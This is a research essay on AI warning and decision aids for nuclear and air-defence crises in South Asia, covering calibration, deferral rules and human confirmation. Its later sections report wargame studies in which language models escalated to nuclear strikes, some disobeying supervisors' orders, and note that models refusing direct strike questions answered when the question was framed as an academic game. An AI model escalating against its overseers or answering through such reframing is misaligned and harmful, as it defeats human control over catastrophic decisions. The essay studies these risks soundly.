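The American records show that a long run of false alarms reveals little about the base rate of attacks. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about warning data between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. None involved an attack. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 2% if one counts only the 147 serious cases and 0.08% if one counts all 3,850, though the true rate could be far below either.

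The same alarm means very different things across this range. The table uses the sensors described above.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms with shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.15% |

Some statisticians doubt that any method could estimate the probability of an attack without past examples. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the information theorist Alon Orlitsky argued that software can predict rare events when they belong to a large family, such as unusual words in a translation. He considered it impossible to predict a nuclear event, which either happens or does not.

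The likelihood ratio is uncertain too, because estimating it requires knowing how an attack would look to the sensors. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prove It Before You Use It* that developers will have to train on simulated attacks, which reproduce whatever intelligence agencies have got wrong about the enemy's missiles. A model that has learned one country's missiles may also misclassify another's. In November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a mass attack after someone accidentally fed them simulated data. An aid trained on simulated attacks might have found that this data closely matched its training examples.

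False alarms can be just as unfamiliar. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. The causes were a falling rocket body, the simulated data, a Soviet training launch and the faulty chip. Training a model on any one of these would have done little to prepare it for the next.

A crisis changes both the chance of an attack and the rate of false alarms. If it raises the chance of an attack tenfold, to 1 in 100, while jets, drones and decoys raise the share of harmless tracks that the aid flags from 1% to 10%, an alarm still means about a 9% chance of attack. Software would report 50% if it adjusted only for the greater danger, or 1% if it adjusted only for the extra false alarms.

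An enemy may also be trying to cause errors. SIPRI warns that machine-learning systems are especially vulnerable to attacks that corrupt their assessments. Falcone and colleagues think a terrorist group or a weaker state would be more likely to fake a missile than to hide a real one, perhaps to start a war between others. If an enemy can imitate a missile's signature at will, the signature is no longer evidence of a missile.

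Some parts of the problem have better data. Developers could check an aid's estimate of the probability that an object is a missile against records of past tests and of the missiles fired in 2025. They have no such records for checking the probability that the missile is part of a nuclear attack, so an aid that merged the two into one figure would make the second estimate look as well supported as the first.

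### Recalibration and ensembles

The simplest fix for an overconfident model is temperature scaling. A classifier gives each label a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number, called the temperature, before they are converted. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the order of the labels. With two labels, a temperature of 2 turns 99% into 91%. Developers choose the temperature by testing on examples they have held back from training.

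Temperature scaling works well on familiar data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it cut one image classifier's ECE from 4.16% to 1.14%. It works much less well when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 models on classifying satellite and aerial images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost all the models became overconfident. For those pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, ECE was 40.0% without temperature scaling and 40.3% with it. The researchers had chosen T on clear images, just as a military would have to choose it on data from before a war. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe changes, recalibration can even make a model's calibration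 worse.

Choosing the right product in peacetime would also be difficult. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the models by calibration on clear images and found that this was almost no help in predicting their ranking under cloud. Models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, the obvious choice for finding missile launchers, became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

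An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, so its confidence drops when they disagree. The best evidence for ensembling comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues' (2025) *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Ensembling was among the most effective ways to keep models calibrated, especially when developers recalibrated each model before averaging. Across the methods they tested, though, better calibration under changed conditions often meant worse calibration on familiar data.

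In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, ensembles only partly corrected the overconfidence, and for one model they made it worse under the heaviest cloud. The members of each ensemble used the same image-processing model and differed only in a small final layer, so they probably shared many errors. Similarly, two radars can both react to the same flock of birds.

### Lists with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list that contains the true label at a rate the user chooses, say 90%. Developers take past tracks whose identity they know and score how badly each track's true label fits the model's output. They then set a threshold that covers 90% of the scores, which for 999 tracks is the 900th lowest score. For a new track, the aid lists every label that scores at or below the threshold. The helicopter at Srinagar might have come out as "drone or helicopter", and the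 crew would have known what to rule out.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the underlying model is, although a poor model produces longer lists. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the new track and the past ones were equally likely to have arrived in any order.

An aid that lists what each track might be can guarantee that the list includes the right answer 90% of the time, but only on average over all tracks. If one track in 1,000 is a nuclear attack, the aid can leave "nuclear attack" off every list and still meet its 90% target. Developers can require 90% separately for each kind of object, but they then need at least nine past attacks to set a threshold, or 99 for a 99% guarantee. With no past attacks, the aid can keep the guarantee only by putting "nuclear attack" on every list, which gives the crew no information about whether a track is an attack.

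A crisis would also break exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the lists leave out the right answer too often when hard cases become more common, as they would on the first night of a war. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) measured the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on eight supply-chain prediction tasks, where the lists were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The share that contained it fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another.

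Lee found that models that relied heavily on one input tended to fail worst, though mainly in one family of models. A track classifier that depended mostly on transponder replies might have a similar weakness, since it could fail if pilots changed their habits.

There are methods for repairing the guarantee. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recovered some of the lost coverage on standard image collections, but the lists of possible answers became longer. A list such as "airliner, drone or missile" may be honest, but it is little help to a crew with 200 seconds.

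### Recognising the unfamiliar

Another approach is to warn the user when an input looks unlike the training data. A model's confidence is a poor guide to this, since Lehmann and colleagues found that their models' confidence stayed high on badly degraded images. They suggest measuring how far the model's internal representation of a new image lies from those of its training images, but it is still unclear whether this leads to better probabilities.

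A detector that flags inputs unlike the aid's training data might have flagged the unusual sunlight behind the Soviet false alarm of 1983. But the first real nuclear attack would be unfamiliar too. A flag is therefore a reason to give the aid's probability less weight, but not a sign that the alarm is false.

In Lee's study, standard tests detected changes in the data in all eight tasks but could not predict which models would fail. A detector might similarly flag nearly every track as unfamiliar on the first night of a war.

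### How confident language models say they are

Users can ask a language model, such as those the Indian Army uses to analyse intelligence, how sure it is. The reply is generated text that may have little to do with the model's accuracy.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. Always guessing at random and reporting 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, but five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser.

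A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, the models mostly reported about 25%, which is encouraging because it suggests that they can detect when they are guessing. But 25% is an obvious neutral choice when there are four listed answers, and the question "Is this a nuclear attack?" has no obvious neutral probability.

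Sánchez's test was closer to intelligence work, since the models had to search a collection of documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. When it reported 90% or more, its average confidence was 93.5% and it was right 89% of the time, even with irrelevant documents mixed in. These figures come from an automatic marker that sometimes rejected correct answers because they were in an unexpected format, so they probably overstate the overconfidence. Confident errors remained common under every marking scheme Sánchez tried.

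Some evidence suggests that developers can make models' stated confidence more accurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence barely follows it. Adjusting the output to match the signal reduced calibration error. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training turned many confident errors into uncertain ones. Both methods learn from questions with known answers, so neither could teach a model how likely a nuclear attack is.

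### Leaving the prior to people

An aid could report only the likelihood ratio and leave the starting probability, or prior, to someone who understands the political situation. A display might read, "If you thought the chance of attack was 1 in 10,000, it is now 1%. If you thought it was 1 in 100, it is now 50%." This would make the otherwise hidden prior visible. A precedent is *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which sets out a Bayesian method for deciding when an analyst should issue a warning and applies it to the days before Pearl Harbor.

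Leaders could not debate the prior while a missile was in the air, so they would have to set it beforehand, perhaps daily. Even then, it could be out of date by evening. They might also count the same evidence twice. If an intelligence report has already raised the prime minister's estimate, and the aid has used the same report, the final probability will be too high.

People's priors are not very reliable either. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) adds that this was true of civilians and soldiers, Americans and others. If an official starts with a probability of 1 in 100 when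 the true figure is 1 in 1,000, an alarm that should raise the probability of an attack to 9% will raise the official's estimate to 50%. However, two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements, and either country could try it.

### Numbers, words and yes or no

Commanders may have no use for an honest probability, because they may misread it or simply want to know whether an attack is under way. Broniatowski (2019) addresses this problem in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, using fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people extract the basic meaning of information. One minister might remember "9%" as "probably nothing", and another as "we may be under nuclear attack".

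Whoever sets the alarm threshold for a yes-or-no display decides in advance how probable an attack must be before the display reports one. That decision belongs more to political leaders than to software engineers.

After the failures over Iraq in 2003, nearly all the intelligence organisations that set rules for expressing probability chose standard phrases tied to ranges, such as "highly likely" for 80–90%, according to *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021). But readers interpret the phrases differently. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the American phrases on 924 people and found that printing the range in brackets beside the phrase helped most. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2023), an experiment with 1,202 people, found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed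 the intended meaning better than words alone.

Verbal probabilities are particularly unsuitable for nuclear warning. The lowest band on the American scale runs from 1% to 5%, so the scale's phrases cannot distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. A phrase such as "attack likely" may also work as an instruction. Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the reverse.

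In experiments, national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who received them in words. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made the weaker judges more overconfident. This is a problem for any scheme that asks leaders to supply the prior probability.

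These experiments used written forecasts, but an officer watching a radar screen may notice only the colour of a symbol. Giving honest probabilities could also make officers trust the aid less over time. Collins and Mandel found that when a forecaster called an event unlikely and it did not happen, people rated the forecaster as less credible if the forecast had used a number. In almost every alarm, a well-calibrated warning aid would call an attack unlikely and no attack would follow.

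## When an aid should withhold a judgement or a recommendation

An aid that has estimated the probability of an attack can report an attack, report that there is none, or defer to a person or a slower check. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when it is best for a classifier to defer.

### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability of an attack, F the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed attack and d the cost of deferring. Reporting "attack" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p)F on average. Reporting "no attack" costs pM on average. The aid should defer when d is smaller than both, which means when

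d/M < p < 1 − d/F

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the simplest version for two classes, in which both errors cost 1 and the aid defers whenever p lies between d and 1 − d. Between nuclear neighbours, the two errors are unlikely to cost the same. A false alarm that reaches political leaders could start a war, whereas leaders who miss a real warning learn of the attack on impact and can still respond with whatever survives. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm has a cost F of 100 and a miss has a cost M of 10.

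| Cost of deferring (d) | Reports "no attack" | Defers | Reports "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 20% | 20% to 98% | above 98% |
| 5 | below 50% | 50% to 95% | above 95% |
| 8 | below 80% | 80% to 92% | above 92% |
| 10 | below 90.9% | never | above 90.9% |

The range narrows as d rises and disappears at d = FM/(F + M), which is about 9.1 here. Beyond that point the aid reports whichever judgement has the lower expected loss, switching from one to the other at p = F/(F + M). The threshold for launching on warning has the same form.

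The rule would have helped at Srinagar in 2019. Suppose that shooting down a friendly helicopter and letting a hostile drone through are each assigned a harm of 100, and a call to air traffic control a harm of 5. The aid would then have deferred if the probability that the object was hostile was between 5% and 95%. In the earlier illustration, the missing transponder reply implied a probability of 93% if crews obeyed the standing order, and 24% if most ignored it. Both figures are within the range, so the aid would have prompted a call to air traffic control whichever assumption its designers had made.

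Whoever sets the two limits also sets the ratio of the costs, perhaps without noticing. F/M equals the lower limit divided by one minus the upper limit, so limits of 20% and 98% imply a ratio of 0.20/0.02, or ten. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulae for converting costs to limits and back, which also allow deferring a real attack to cost more than deferring a harmless track. Officials could use them to work out the ratio that an engineer's settings imply and ask political leaders whether they accept it.

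*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. The 2020 paper partly answers this, because the aid only needs to know which side of a limit p is on. If the limit is 80%, it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%. But for a nuclear attack, even which side of the limit p is on is uncertain. If two independent sensors both report an attack, the chance of attack is 99%, 91% or 9%, depending on whether the chance beforehand was 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. With d at 2, the aid would report an attack in the first case, defer in the second, and report no attack in the third.

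### When the window closes

The penalty for deferring, d, reflects the person's time, the mistakes the person may make and the risk that the answer comes too late. That risk grows as time runs out. Suppose d is 2 with 200 seconds left, 5 with 100 seconds left and 10 with 20 seconds left, and that a track has a 93% chance of being an attack throughout. The aid defers at 200 seconds and again at 100, then reports an attack in the last 20 seconds because d has risen. A crew would naturally assume that the aid had received new evidence, although nothing about the track has changed.

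The tracks that leave the least time for a decision also tend to have the least data. A low-flying cruise missile may first appear on radar less than a minute from its target, so the aid has only a few echoes and no time to hand the case to anyone. Under Chow's rule, the aid then gives a judgement when it has the least evidence. This is sensible if the probabilities and losses are right, because a good guess is more useful than an answer that arrives after impact, but a few echoes are a poor basis for trusting the probability.

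Once the aid can no longer defer, its threshold for reporting an attack depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. In the example, it reports "no attack" unless p exceeds 90.9%. A crew defending an air base in wartime may consider a missed missile far worse than a wasted interceptor. If F is 10 and M is 100, the aid reports an attack whenever p exceeds 9.1%.

One answer is to choose in advance a non-escalatory default for deferred cases that nobody resolves in time. Under that default, the track stays marked "unidentified", people on the base take shelter, and nobody retaliates or raises nuclear readiness because of the track. Khan's "pause-and-verify" rule works this way, as an automated system that receives no second confirmation does not engage further targets.

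Holding back by default can increase the expected loss. For the 93% track, the expected loss is 7 from reporting an attack and 9.3 from holding back, so the default adds 2.3. But if an overconfident model produced the 93% and the true chance is 9%, the expected loss is 91 from reporting an attack and 0.9 from holding back. Wherever a false alarm is the worse mistake, the default therefore protects against bad calibration while adding little expected loss. Where a missed attack is worse, it can add a lot. With F at 10 and M at 100, holding fire on a track with a 50% chance of being hostile has an expected loss of 50, compared with 5 for firing. Each decision therefore needs its own default, and firing an interceptor over one's own territory may be a reasonable one in wartime even though retaliating is not.

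An enemy who knew the default could try to exploit it, for instance by flying low or disguising its missiles, so that the defender hesitates until it is too late. Payne (2026) found something similar in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study in which language models played rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its word. It lost every such game against the other two models, which treated its restraint as an opportunity in their written reasoning. However, the rules gave territory to whichever side took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap, so the more restrained side was bound to lose territory.

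A state whose default lasts only a few minutes can still respond afterwards. An adversary would gain from exploiting that default at the nuclear level only if its first strike destroyed most of the forces that could retaliate after impact. The objection that an adversary could exploit a default is stronger in air defence, where each hesitation could mean losing a radar or a runway. A military might reasonably keep its air-defence defaults secret and vary them, while announcing that it will take no nuclear step on an unconfirmed warning.

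### Learning when the person does better

Chow's rule applies the same penalty for deferring to every case, but people are better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained models to answer a case or "pass" it to a person, taking into account how that person tended to decide. They called this learning to defer. They found that passing some cases to people greatly improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, even when those people were inconsistent or biased.

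Suppose an aid is 70% likely to be right about each of two tracks. The first is slow and close to the base, and the duty officer, who can telephone the controllers, is right about such tracks 95% of the time. The second is fast and low, and the officer is right about such tracks 60% of the time. Chow's rule, with a single value of d, treats the two tracks alike. An aid that has learned the officer's record leaves the first to the officer and judges the second itself.

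Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a method that needs only past cases with the person's decisions and the right answers. It trains a classifier, which gives the aid's answer, and a rejector, which chooses between the aid and the person. Standard training methods cannot directly minimise the number of mistakes the pair makes, because that number changes in jumps as the settings vary. They therefore devised a smooth substitute that, with enough data, leads to the same best rule.

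Later researchers extended the method to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several of these extensions can fail to find a faultless division of labour even when the models in training could represent one. At an air base, having several experts is useful mainly because they have different information. At Srinagar, an aid that could defer to the missile crew but not to the air traffic controllers would have gained little by deferring.

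Learned deferral depends on a record of how people perform. An air force could use its exercises to build one for drones, helicopters and airliners, but not for nuclear attacks. Officers who do well in a calm exercise may also do worse when a war begins.

### Many deferrals to one crew

According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most deferral methods learn from a fixed set of past cases and do not learn how good each person is as work comes in. The paper proposes a method that learns this during the work while respecting long-run limits such as staffing. Such a limit can keep a crew's average workload reasonable over a month without preventing overload in its busiest three minutes.

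Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, come closer to that problem. In their model, a language model answers questions as they arrive, and each answer comes with a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for human experts. It pays for every wrong answer it accepts, for every question it defers, and for every moment a question spends waiting. They prove that the best policy defers when the language model's accuracy at that confidence level falls below

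1 − (marginal cost of deferral / cost of a wrong answer)

Each question that an aid defers to a person delays later ones, so the threshold for deferring depends on the backlog. When the queue is full, the aid cannot defer, and its answer is used however unreliable it is.

Total waiting time rises faster than the number of cases. In a simple version of the model, where experts finish at most one case at a time, the total wait for b cases is proportional to b(b + 1)/2, so ten cases produce 55 times as much waiting as one. If a crew needs 30 seconds for each track and 30 doubtful tracks arrive together, clearing them all takes 15 minutes. In a 200-second window, the crew can settle only six, leaving 24 unsettled.

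Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, that questions can wait indefinitely with a penalty for delay, and that each question's difficulty is independent of the last. These assumptions would not hold in an air-defence post. Doubtful tracks are likely to come in bursts, because the same jamming or bad weather makes many doubtful at once. An enemy can also create a burst on purpose. Many of the roughly 600 drones in Pakistan's second large raid of May 2025 were cheap decoys, and a raid like that could fill the queue of questions as well as reveal radars.

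When the queue of deferred cases fills, a designer must decide whether to apply the aid's answer or the default to the rest. The default is safer for anything that could lead to retaliation, since the aid deferred those cases for being unreliable on them. The aid could also group tracks that share a cause and report once that 30 echoes all look like jamming. The crew should then first see the tracks where a check could still finish in time and change the outcome.

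Saketos and colleagues' system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. A system that overestimates its accuracy on one kind of case stops deferring those cases to experts, and then gets no evidence that could correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the worst plausible accuracy until experts have reviewed enough cases. On quieter days, an air force could get much the same benefit by having officers check a random sample of the tracks its aid did not defer.

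### Language models in simulated crises

The aid discussed so far only judges what an object is. A recommendation aid also proposes what to do. Most public evidence on how software behaves in that role comes from tests of language models in simulated crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran the best-known early war games with five models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) reports that the most escalatory model was the only one its developer had not trained on human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models,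 in which some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes and better reasoning did not help.

Payne's games were longer and used more recent models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

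| Result | Payne's 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least one tactical nuclear strike | 95% of games |
| At least one threat of strategic nuclear attack | 76% of games |
| All-out strategic nuclear attack | Three times, once by deliberate choice |
| Opponent backed down after a nuclear threat or strike | 25% of the time |
| Use of any of the eight options for concession or surrender | Never |

The other two all-out attacks came from a rule that sometimes turned a chosen action into a more violent one, to imitate accidents.

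In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those without a deadline and in all of those with one. On Payne's escalation scale, where 450 marks the first nuclear use and 1,000 all-out war, its median peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a military that tests a recommendation aid only on problems without a deadline could miss how it behaves when told that time is running out.

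Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would run a real crisis. They are not surprised that models escalate, since the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. A command post also has staff who argue, lawyers, incomplete reports and people who expect to live with the result.

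These criticisms matter less when the question is what a model would recommend, because that question is about the model's own behaviour. But the game itself may have produced that behaviour. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The models also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson cannot tell which difference from Payne's design changed the models' behaviour.

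Few studies compare models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 107 national security experts and players simulated by models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

The largest test so far uses written scenarios instead of a game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked what a named country should do. They varied the country and some of the wording, put every prompt to each model five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of escalation answers, and either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%, depending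 on the model.

In the same scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 19.9% of the time when advising Pakistan and 11.2% when advising India. For the Chinese model GLM-4.7, the figures were 34.6% and 16.3%. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because Pakistan, unlike India, threatens early nuclear use. But two ministries using the same product in the same crisis could receive quite different advice, and neither would see the other's.

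The answers were also unstable. They matched across all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A designer could have the aid run each question five times and withhold its recommendation unless all the answers match. At these rates, it would withhold a recommendation on 57% of escalation questions. The recommendations it did give would not necessarily be safe, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

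A buyer cannot rely on a model's own refusals. Touchent (2026) reports in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models Touchent tested also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

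### Describing and recommending

On this evidence, a language model should not rank options in a nuclear crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, similarly proposes that wargames using language models should not inform crisis response unless someone has made a safety case that outsiders can audit. For now, Matlin would use such games only to find faults in the models.

An aid that only describes the situation avoids giving unstable advice, but it can still steer its users through the order in which it presents information and the labels it uses. A label such as "missile attack" comes close to recommending a response. Slovic and Lin warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, and a leader with a few minutes cannot read a long summary, however neutral it is. A useful description would fit on one screen and show where the sensor readings match, where they conflict, what evidence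 would settle the question, and when that evidence would arrive.

Listing options can also help, because frightened people think of fewer alternatives and a list prepared in peacetime can remind them of the quiet ones. But the list has to include those options, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs left out private signals, consulting allies and asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the eight models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across the whole sample, the alternatives the models wrote mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

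Adding milder options is not enough if a model then ranks them. Payne's models had eight ways to make concessions and never used one. It would be safer if people wrote the list beforehand, always included waiting and calling the other side, and had the software leave it unranked. Each option could show when it expires. "Wait until 02:40, when the second radar will have a track" is easier to choose than "do nothing". A leader who sees that retaliation will still be possible in an hour also has less reason to order it now.

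It makes more sense for an aid to rank options for air defence than for retaliation. Physics mostly determines which battery can reach a missile in time, and testers can check an aid's recommendations against trial results. The decision to retaliate depends on what a government values and how its rival will respond, and there are no past nuclear exchanges to learn from. The same software could therefore rank interceptors for the crew but only describe the situation to the prime minister, without recommending whether to retaliate.

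None of these studies shows how a minister would use either kind of aid. Jensen and colleagues leave open whether the tendencies they measured would change anyone's decision. Ministries could test this in crisis exercises by giving some teams a description, some an unranked list and some a ranked one, and recording how often each team waits or makes a telephone call. The exercises should also include unanswered calls, as on the morning of 10 May 2025.

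## Whether human confirmation means anything in a few minutes

Governments promise that a person will make the final decision, whatever an AI aid reports or recommends. That promise protects nobody if the person lacks the time to check the aid's output, other information to check it against, or the freedom to reject it.

### A budget in seconds

The flat trajectory towards Delhi takes about 300 seconds. The first two deductions below come from Mian and colleagues' 2003 study. The other four are fairly generous assumptions.

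| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The missile rises into the radar's view | 87 | 213 |
| The radar establishes where it is heading | 20 | 193 |
| The track and the aid's label reach a national command post (assumed) | 15 | 178 |
| An officer gets the prime minister on a secure line (assumed) | 60 | 118 |
| The officer explains the situation (assumed) | 30 | 88 |
| The prime minister's order reaches the people who must act (assumed) | 30 | 58 |

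All the checking and thinking must fit into the last 58 seconds. Halving the assumed time for each step would leave about two minutes, while doubling it would mean the order arrived more than a minute after the missile. The American officers who dealt with the faulty chip in 1980 had three minutes to give a verdict, the same as the total time left here once the track reaches the command post.

An aid can shorten some of these steps by labelling a track sooner or sending it to the right desk, but it cannot make a prime minister answer the phone faster.

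The time budget applies only to actions that must happen before impact, such as sounding sirens, moving leaders to shelter or firing an interceptor. Nuclear retaliation is one of these actions only if a government has decided that it must happen before impact.

Low-flying cruise missiles leave much less time. Pakistan says it had 30 to 45 seconds at Nur Khan in May 2025, and the whole flight from the nearest part of the Line of Control would have taken about 80 seconds. The Indian missile that hit the helicopter at Budgam flew for about 12 seconds, so the table uses 12 seconds for an interceptor. The table's 10- and 5-second figures are assumptions.

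| | Detected 30 s before impact | Detected 45 s before impact | Tracked from launch, 80 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming and labelling the track | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Passing it to a missile unit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flight of the interceptor | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Left for a person | 3 | 18 | 53 |

Even these remaining times are slightly too long, because an interceptor has to meet a supersonic missile some distance from the target. In three seconds an operator can press a key, in 18 he can look at one other display, and in 53 he could perhaps call the air traffic controllers and get an answer. Detecting the missile earlier, with a forward or airborne radar, gives him far more time than a faster classifier could, since the classifier can save at most part of the first ten seconds.

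### Approving, checking and refusing

"A human confirmed it" can mean three different things. The person may have seen the output and pressed the key to approve it. They may have checked it against evidence that the aid did not use. Or they may have had real power to refuse, so that saying no would have stopped the action without damaging their career. Someone can have done or had any one of these without the others. A junior operator may check the output and find a fault but be unable to stop a colonel, and a colonel with full authority may have only the aid's own screen to look at.

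Let h be the share of correct alarms that a person confirms, and f the share of false alarms that the same person confirms. By Bayes' rule, a confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by h/f. In the earlier example, an alarm means a 9% chance of attack, or odds of about 1 to 10 before confirmation.

| What the person does | Correct alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed | h/f | Chance of attack once confirmed |
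|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 9% |
| Looks again at the same screen | 98% | 90% | 1.1 | 10% |
| Checks an independent source | 98% | 5% | 20 | 66% |

The shares are invented, but an air force could measure the real ones for drones and aircraft by planting false alarms in exercises. It could not learn them from the ordinary record of approvals. If officers refused none of an aid's last 500 recommendations, the record would look the same whether the aid had made no mistakes or the officers had not been checking. Even if the Indian Army published how often the human in its loop refused a target in 2025, readers could not tell from that figure alone how carefully that person had checked.

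A weak confirmation can do harm. A minister who hears that two officers have confirmed an attack will probably treat this as new evidence, although the chance of attack may have risen only from 9% to 10%. Military procedures could use different words for approving a warning and verifying it, so that "approved" is never reported up the chain of command as "verified". A message might then read "approved by the duty officer, not checked by a second sensor". The few extra seconds needed to say this would be worthwhile.

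### What Petrov had

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov dismissed a Soviet satellite alarm that the system had given its highest reliability rating.

He had very little evidence from other sensors. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but missiles from America would not have come over their horizon for several more minutes, so the lack of a detection was only weak evidence against an attack. He did have knowledge from outside the system, about how immature it was and how the United States would probably begin a war.

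In later interviews Petrov said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. His judgement still made sense, because an officer should not report an attack at 50% if starting a war by mistake is worse than losing some minutes of warning. He also had no authority to launch anything. He was doubting a report, and his superiors could have overruled him.

He had little permission to doubt the alarm. The Soviet military did not reward him, and reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm. Officers who hear of such a case may decide it is safer for them to pass an alarm upwards and let someone else risk being wrong.

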